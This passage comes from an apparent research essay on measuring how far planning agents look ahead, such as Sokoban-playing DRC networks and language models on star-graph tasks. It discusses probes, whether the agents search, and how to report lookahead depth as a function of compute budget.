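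However, the timing of a push doesn't show how far ahead the agent looked before making it. The agent may have avoided a trap only two pushes away. DRC(1,1) also delayed its first three boxes on newly solved levels, even though it showed no tendency to solve longer levels with more time. An agent can therefore become less greedy without any sign that it is planning further ahead.

The comparison also has a selection problem. It includes only levels that the agent failed without thinking steps, and hasty pushes may be common in all failed attempts. Researchers could check this by examining the 2.23 percent of levels that the agent solved only without thinking steps. If its failed attempts with thinking steps on those levels also have early pushes, the pattern is partly explained by failure itself.

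The agent may also act early because thinking reduces its reward in training. Six steps take away 0.6 points, while a net gain of 4.64 percentage points in the success rate on medium levels adds about 0.46 points in finishing bonuses, before counting extra boxes or shorter solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that an agent could score higher on average by acting quickly and accepting some failures. An early push therefore doesn't prove that the agent was unable to look further.

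### The comparison with A*

A* search repeatedly expands the position with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues estimated the remaining steps by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. They compared the number of positions A* had to expand with the number of thinking steps the agent needed. The correlation was only weakly positive, and the results were noisy at small budgets.

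This makes it unlikely that the agent does the same work as this version of A*, but it is much weaker evidence against search in general. The researchers note that the agent may use different rules of thumb to decide what to consider, so a level that is hard for A* may be easy for the agent. If the agent also extends many routes at once, its thinking time should depend more on the length of the routes than on the number of positions. That would fit both the weak correlation here and the stronger one with solution length.

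### Whether the agent searches

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They based this mainly on the A* result and on the lack of any representation of the value of rival plans.

The researchers trained probes to predict the agent's own estimate of its future reward. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variation. Probes that read only the average activation of each channel did nearly as well, at 95.2 to 99.5 percent. The researchers thought these probes were probably counting the squares the agent would step on, which almost determines the reward. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2 percent, but the researchers saw no sign that they detected the values of different plans.

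In the 2026 study, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels act somewhat like a value function, because they spread signals for a route from targets and against it from obstacles, and the stronger of two conflicting routes wins. They relate parts of the network to the four components of a search algorithm listed in an appendix: a representation of states, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for the final choice. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal planning. In the abstract, they more cautiously describe the method as a "planning-like algorithm".

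The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the earlier probes tested for a separate score for each complete plan, while the later study found a preference spread across the squares of a route. This preference doesn't include the penalty for a longer route and is biased towards some directions, so it matches the training reward poorly. Whether the agent searches therefore depends partly on whether this kind of preference counts as an evaluation.

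We think the evidence now favours a limited form of search, since the network compares competing routes and abandons blocked ones. But this doesn't show that thinking time deepens lookahead. Extra ticks can extend a route, suppress a competing route or remove a dead end, and sometimes do all three, so a test of lookahead needs levels that separate these effects.

### Measurement errors

A probe may fail at early ticks even if the network already has a plan, because the network represents the plan differently there. Neither team that probed DRC agents trained its probes on all the ticks it later applied them to, so this difference in representation could account for some of the rise in accuracy during thinking steps.

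Training another probe on the early ticks can help to separate these explanations.

| Late-trained probe at early ticks | Early-trained probe at early ticks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The plan is present in a different form |
| Poor | Poor | The plan is missing, or neither probe can read it |
| Good | Good | The plan is already present in much the same form |

The early-trained probe needs a baseline that reads only the board, because the probe may learn to predict easy pushes by itself. Even a good probe can rely on channels that only correlate with the plan. In the 2026 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier probes gave weight to such channels as well as to the path channels. If these correlations change over time, probe accuracy can change while the plan stays the same.

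The test levels can also hide growth. The median solution in the unfiltered training set is 30 steps, so about half of those levels can't reveal lookahead beyond that distance. A depth curve from such levels may flatten because the solutions end, not because the agent has reached its ceiling. A measured ceiling that moves when researchers switch to levels with longer solutions is a sign of this problem. Easy levels also leave little room for improvement. DRC(3,3) solved 99.3 percent of the unfiltered test levels without thinking steps.

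Finally, a longer plan may be wrong, even if the agent follows it. When two routes for the same box are active together, a count of planned squares includes both, although the agent can use only one, so the count can fall when the agent chooses the right route. Researchers should therefore check whether the planned pushes would solve the level. Many levels have several good solutions, and this check accepts any of them.

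### A checklist for testing lookahead

1. **Vary required lookahead and the compute budget together.** Run the same weights on every combination, and use the same levels at every budget. Include problems too long for the largest budget, so that the end of the test set doesn't look like a ceiling. If lookahead is deepening, K₅₀ should rise with required lookahead.
2. **Retrain the probes at each budget.** Test each probe at the other budgets too, and compare it with a board-only baseline. Check whether the plans are correct as well as whether the agent follows them.
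3. **Intervene on distant steps.** Erase a distant part of the plan after a long thinking period and see whether the first move returns to the greedy one. Then write the missing part into the hidden state after a short period and see whether the agent makes the better move. Edit unrelated squares to the same degree as a control.
4. **Hold breadth fixed.** Keep the number of options and tempting mistakes the same as the required lookahead increases. Then vary each of them separately at one length, to measure how much of the thinking time they account for.

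## How to report a depth that depends on computation

### What belongs to the weights

A network's lookahead depth depends on how much computation it does before acting, as well as on its weights. The corridor agent of Bush and colleagues had a solved depth of 2 when it moved immediately and at least 14 after three thinking steps, with the same weights both times.

One reply is that something did stay the same. For each compute budget B, the weights w give one depth, and the relationship between the two,

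L_w(B) = lookahead depth at budget B,

doesn't change when a researcher picks another budget. The boiling point of water works in a similar way. It depends on air pressure, so "water boils at 100 °C" is incomplete, but the whole curve of boiling point against pressure is a property of water. By this argument, the depth curve belongs to the weights, and so does its ceiling.

This is right as long as everything else stays fixed. The curve also depends on the measure, the threshold and the test levels, and for a language model it depends on the prompt. In the star-graph tests of Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached five steps with no examples in its prompt and seven with three examples, with the same weights and with reasoning off. Even a ceiling therefore needs a description of the test used to measure it.

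The phrase "this model looks N steps ahead" omits the thinking budget, the success threshold and the type of level tested. For the corridor agent, N is 2 if the phrase means "at every budget" and at least 14 if it means "at some budget". A complete statement would be "with three thinking steps, the agent solves at least half of the corridor levels of length 14".

Even a paper's own abstract can omit the qualifications on a result. Taufeeque and colleagues write in their abstract that their agent's plan "predicts its future actions about 50 steps in advance". The result in the body covers only box moves on hard levels, after the first five steps of each episode.

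### Five ways to report a depth

Suppose two invented agents have these depth curves, where K is the number of thinking steps:

L_A(K) = min(8 + 2K, 12) and L_B(K) = min(4 + 4K, 28).

The curves themselves are one possible report. The table shows what the shorter reports would give.

| Report | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at the default budget (no thinking steps) | 8 | 4 |
| Highest depth found | 12 | 28 |
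| Rate, in squares per thinking step | 2 | 4 |
| Ceiling, in squares | 12 | 28 |
| Thinking steps needed for depth 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Thinking steps needed for depth 20 | Never reaches it | 4 |

Agent A looks further ahead than agent B at the default budget, the two are equal at two thinking steps, and agent B looks further ahead with more than two. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed similar ways to report the general ability of AI agents, with money, time or tokens as the budget. Much of its analysis still applies if depth replaces the score.

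**One figure at the default budget** is the simplest report and describes the system in ordinary use. METR considers a score at a fixed budget sufficient for most purposes if scores level off at a low budget. If they don't, the choice of budget can determine the result. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on cybersecurity tasks with different token limits. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time. This was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A lookahead depth reported at one budget can mislead in the same way, although task length is a different measure.

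**The highest figure found** is more useful to someone who wants to know what a system could do. It is a poor guide to ordinary use, and even less informative without the budget that produced it. It also tends to be too high, because researchers pick the best of several noisy results. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 40 levels, however long it thinks. If researchers test it separately at eight budgets, the best of the eight success rates will average about 61 percent. They can avoid this bias by choosing the best budget on one set of levels and measuring depth on another.

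**The full depth curve** lets readers work out any of the other reports. It takes more measurements, and it may not rank two systems, because their curves can cross, as they do here.

**A rate and a ceiling** condense the curve into a few numbers. The idea is much older than these networks. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered robots that have more time for some decisions than for others, such as one that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. They proposed anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return an answer, and whose answers improve with time. A performance profile gives the value of the answer after each amount of computing time t. One of their profiles is

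value = λt for t < τ, and λτ from then on.

Here λ is the rate and λτ is the ceiling. The curves of agents A and B have the same shape, with a starting depth added.

Dean and Boddy used such profiles to divide a robot's thinking time between several coming events. When returns diminish, the robot should always work on the event where the next moment of thought adds most. A rate is useful for the same reason, because it shows how much one more thinking step adds. But Dean and Boddy assume that extra time never makes an answer worse, and the Sokoban agent did slightly worse on medium levels after more than 16 thinking steps. Another of their profiles, which gives no value until time τ and full value afterwards, may fit a route that grows from both ends better than a steady rate does.

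A single rate can also hide large differences between inputs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers that follow arrows between points. One model with fixed weights mostly advanced one point per loop on one walk and two points per loop on another, so an average of 1.5 points per loop would describe neither walk.

The rate can also vary within a walk. Sesodia and colleagues probed a two-layer block that ran 16 times on 12-hop questions. The second point of the walk was easiest to read after loop 4 and the twelfth after loop 16, a rate of 10 points in 12 loops, or about 0.8 per loop. But the first point was easiest to read after loop 7, later than the second. A report should therefore give the range a rate covers and how much the rate varies.

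**The budget needed to reach a given depth** suits an engineer who knows how much lookahead a task requires. One example is K₅₀, the number of thinking steps an agent needs to solve half of a set of levels. But a system may never reach the target, as with agent A and depth 20. Comparing budgets at an easy target can also miss the most important kind of progress. METR points to evidence of such progress, with newer models achieving scores that earlier ones could hardly have achieved at any budget.

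### Matching the report to its purpose

For predicting how a system will behave in use, the best depth to report is the one it reaches with the thinking time it will have there. A maximum depth that takes 16 thinking steps to reach matters little if the system always has to move immediately.

To compare models, researchers need the same levels, the same measure and at least two budgets, so that a crossing might show up. Testers have long compared chess programs at stated budgets. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the time allowed (40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour) and the latest machine used. For each rating, it also gives the number of games, the opponents' average rating and a 95 percent confidence interval.

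CCRL, another group that rates chess programs, lets its testers use different machines and adjusts the clock to compensate. Its main time limit is equivalent to 40 moves in 15 minutes on one particular Intel processor. Testers run a standard program on their own machine to find the equivalent time. Under an earlier version of the rules, the formula was

minutes for 40 moves = 40 × benchmark time in seconds / 48,

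so a machine that took 55 seconds got 46 minutes. CCRL also keeps a separate list for fast games, with two minutes per player plus one second per move. The two lists amount to a performance curve with two points.

CCRL also turns off pondering, in which a program computes during its opponent's turn. Otherwise, a program could use computation that its own clock did not count. The hidden state that a DRC agent carries over from earlier moves is a similar source of uncounted computation, so a depth report should specify whether that state was empty at the start.

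To bound what a system could do, the report should give the highest depth found, the largest budget tested, and whether depth was still rising at that budget. AISI did this in its cyberattack tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It stated that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens and that it expected further gains beyond it. Without those two statements, readers could have mistaken the result for the model's maximum.

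### Systems that set their own budget

Some systems set their own computation time, so they have no single default budget. A report on such a system needs to include both the distribution of budgets the system used and a depth curve measured at forced budgets.

The Looped Actor of Rusch and colleagues could run up to 16 loops per move, but more than 95 percent of its runs stopped earlier, so "up to 16 loops" is accurate but describes few of its decisions. An average is also incomplete, because some moves on Boxoban took many more loops than usual. A median, a 95th percentile and the share of decisions that hit the limit would describe the loop counts better. Reporting solved and failed levels separately would also help, because the counts followed different patterns in the two.

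The depth at the average budget can differ greatly from the average depth. If p(B) is the share of decisions made at budget B, then

average depth = Σ p(B) × L(B).

Suppose agent B takes no thinking steps before half of its decisions and 12 before the other half. It averages 6 steps per decision, and taking 6 steps every time would give a depth of 28. But its depth is 4 when it takes no steps and 28 when it takes 12, so its average depth is 16.

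Even this calculation assumes that the same curve applies to easy and hard positions. That may not be true of a system that thinks longer about hard positions, and researchers would then need a separate curve for each level of difficulty. METR also notes that the curve depends on whether every task gets the same fixed budget or the system divides an average budget between tasks. Researchers should label the budget axis with the type of budget they used.

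### A complete report on an invented agent

The report below uses invented data for a DRC(3,3) agent on corridor levels like those of Bush and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | One DRC(3,3), with the same weights throughout |
| Measure | Solved depth |
| Threshold | 80 percent of levels solved, at the stated length and every shorter one |
| Unit | Squares of corridor |
| Levels | 200 separate designs at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 |
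| Budgets | 0 to 16 thinking steps, or 9 to 153 serial layers before the first move |
| Starting state | Empty hidden state; pacing before the first push counts as a failure |
| Shortcut check | In 200 similar levels where the tempting push is harmless and saves time, the agent makes it in 93 percent |
| Causal check | At length 16 after eight thinking steps, erasing the four furthest squares of the plan brings back the bad push in 71 percent of levels, compared with 6 percent for equally large edits elsewhere |
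| Uncertainty | 95 percent intervals of at most 7 percentage points either way, for these weights only |

The next table gives the curve, with the success rate at every length and budget.

| Thinking steps | Serial layers | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 12 | Length 16 | Length 20 | Length 24 | Solved depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 96% | 61% | 22% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 4 |
| 1 | 18 | 98% | 88% | 47% | 19% | 7% | 3% | 8 |
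| 2 | 27 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 45% | 16% | 6% | 12 |
| 4 | 45 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 86% | 52% | 21% | 16 |
| 8 | 81 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 63% | 30% | 16 |
| 16 | 153 | 98% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 61% | 29% | 16 |

The agent solves at least 80 percent of corridor levels up to length 4 when it has to move immediately, and up to length 16 when it has four thinking steps. Giving it 16 thinking steps does not increase that length further.

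The depth of 12 at two thinking steps is the least certain entry in the last column. The agent solved 84 percent of those levels, with a 95 percent interval from about 79 to 89 percent, so the true rate may be below the threshold. The plateau is more certain, because the best result at length 20 is 63 percent and its interval ends at about 70. The levels go up to length 24, so a lack of longer levels did not cause the plateau. The researchers tested only every fourth length, so the measured ceiling could be anywhere from 16 to 19 squares.

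The full table also shows a gain that the solved depth does not reflect. At length 20, success rose from 52 percent with four thinking steps to 63 percent with eight. With a 60 percent threshold, the solved depth would have risen from 16 to 20.

The shortcut check rules out an agent that never pushes a box onto a target at an entrance, because such an agent would also avoid the harmless push. The causal check tests whether the far end of the plan affects the first push, which a success rate can't measure directly.

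### The 50-step figure in the same form

The best-known depth figure for Sokoban has many blanks when it is set out in this way.

| Item | Published figure from Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Network | One DRC(3,3), out of five trained from different random starting points |
| Measure | Probe depth, for box moves |
| Threshold | 90 percent of moves predicted |
| Depth and unit | 50 environment steps |
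| Levels | Hard Boxoban levels |
| Budget | **Blank** (a mixture of budgets) |
| Curve over budgets | **Blank** |
| Range of budgets tested | **Blank** |
| Starting state | Carried over from at least five earlier steps |
| Baseline at each distance | **Blank** |
| Causal check | For the next push only; **blank** for distant pushes |
| Uncertainty of the 50-step figure | **Blank** |

The figure combines states whose computation differs by a factor of more than ten, even if the agent had no thinking steps. The earliest state in the probe's data comes from the sixth step of an episode, when the agent has run 18 ticks. Episodes can last 120 steps, so a prediction made 50 steps ahead can come from as late as step 70, after 210 ticks.

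A fair one-sentence summary is that, once the agent has played at least five steps of a hard level, a linear probe can predict at least 90 percent of its box moves 50 environment steps in advance.

The missing baseline could matter a lot. Rusch and colleagues' probe identified the Looped Actor's next optimal push 50 percent of the time after one loop. A guess among all 16 options would be right 6 percent of the time, but a guess among only the unobstructed pushes would be right 42 percent of the time. Distant box moves in Sokoban may be easier or harder to guess than that, and we can't tell which from the 50-step figure alone.

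Taufeeque and colleagues have released their trained networks, probes and code, so other researchers could supply most of the missing information without training a new agent.

### Is a curve too expensive to measure?

If each budget is twice the last, measuring the whole curve takes less than twice the computation of testing the largest budget alone. For example, testing budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units takes 31 units in total.

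Testing a DRC agent at several thinking budgets can take even less computation. An agent that waits for 16 thinking steps passes through every smaller budget, so researchers can save its hidden state after each step and have a copy continue playing from that state. METR points out that one long run can replace several short ones only if each run depends on the past and not on what the system expects to come. A Sokoban agent that does not know how long it will have to wait meets this condition. A language model that knows its token limit may not meet it, since it could plan its reasoning to fit the limit.

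The objection is much stronger for large language models. AISI acknowledges that the most informative tests may be expensive, and is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computation stops helping a model solve harder tasks. Small budgets can miss many tasks that a model is able to solve. In AISI's earlier tests, models solved about 8 percent of its cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

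Predictions from runs with few thinking steps can also be too high. Agent B gains exactly four squares per step up to four thinking steps, so a straight line through those results would predict a depth of 68 at 16 steps, but its actual depth there is 28. A prediction like this needs to be checked with at least one run at a high number of steps.

Researchers who can test only one compute budget can still report that budget with the depth and say they don't know whether the depth would keep rising with more computation. This requires no extra experiments, and it keeps readers from treating the depth as a fixed property of the model.

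### Can different kinds of budget be compared?

CCRL can convert thinking time between machines because they all run the same kind of program, and a benchmark measures how fast each machine runs it. No similar benchmark could convert a Sokoban agent's ticks into a language model's reasoning tokens, because a tick and a token involve different computations. Counting serial layers or total arithmetic operations allows a rough conversion, but the two counts can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

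Many comparisons don't need a conversion. If two systems' depths have levelled off on the same problems, researchers can compare the depths they reached directly. To compare how strongly depth depends on computation, they can express each budget as a multiple of the system's default. This could show, for example, that one system doubles its depth with four times its default computation while another gains nothing, but it wouldn't show which system is more efficient.

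Someone choosing between two systems can use time or money as a common unit, but either choice involves a judgement about what should count. CCRL bases its adjustment on a single processor core, so a program that can use several cores keeps that advantage. Similarly, a comparison by time favours a network that does much of its work in parallel, even if it needs more arithmetic in total.

Some models have two separate limits on computation, such as the number of loops and the number of written tokens. A single curve cannot describe such a model, because the benefit of another loop may depend on how much text the model has written. Researchers could instead report the depth at every combination in a small grid, such as three loop counts by three token limits. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the related problem of controlling a system made of several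 anytime algorithms.

### Is a measured ceiling only a lower bound?

A system whose depth plateaus in a test may still be able to look further. A larger budget might help, as it did on the one large level that Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved only with 128 thinking steps. A better prompt or further training might also increase the maximum depth, though training changes the weights and so produces a different curve.

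The remedy is to report the depth as a lower bound and explain why, as Xu and colleagues do for GPT-5.4's seven steps. They couldn't fine-tune that model, and fine-tuning had worked at least as well as putting examples in the prompt for every other language model they tested. They also name the exact version of the model and state that its reasoning was turned off, so others can repeat the test.

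The maximum measured depth is a reliable lower bound only if the researchers have dealt with errors that can inflate it. These errors can come from shortcuts, plans that the network doesn't use, and choosing the best of several noisy results.

Reporting an upper bound on depth requires both a flat curve and a reason why more computation can't help. For the Sokoban agent on zig-zag levels, part of the reason is that the signal carrying the plan fades with distance and waiting does not restore it. We have no comparable explanation for GPT-5.4 on star graphs, so the evidence supports only "at least seven steps, with reasoning off and three examples in the prompt."
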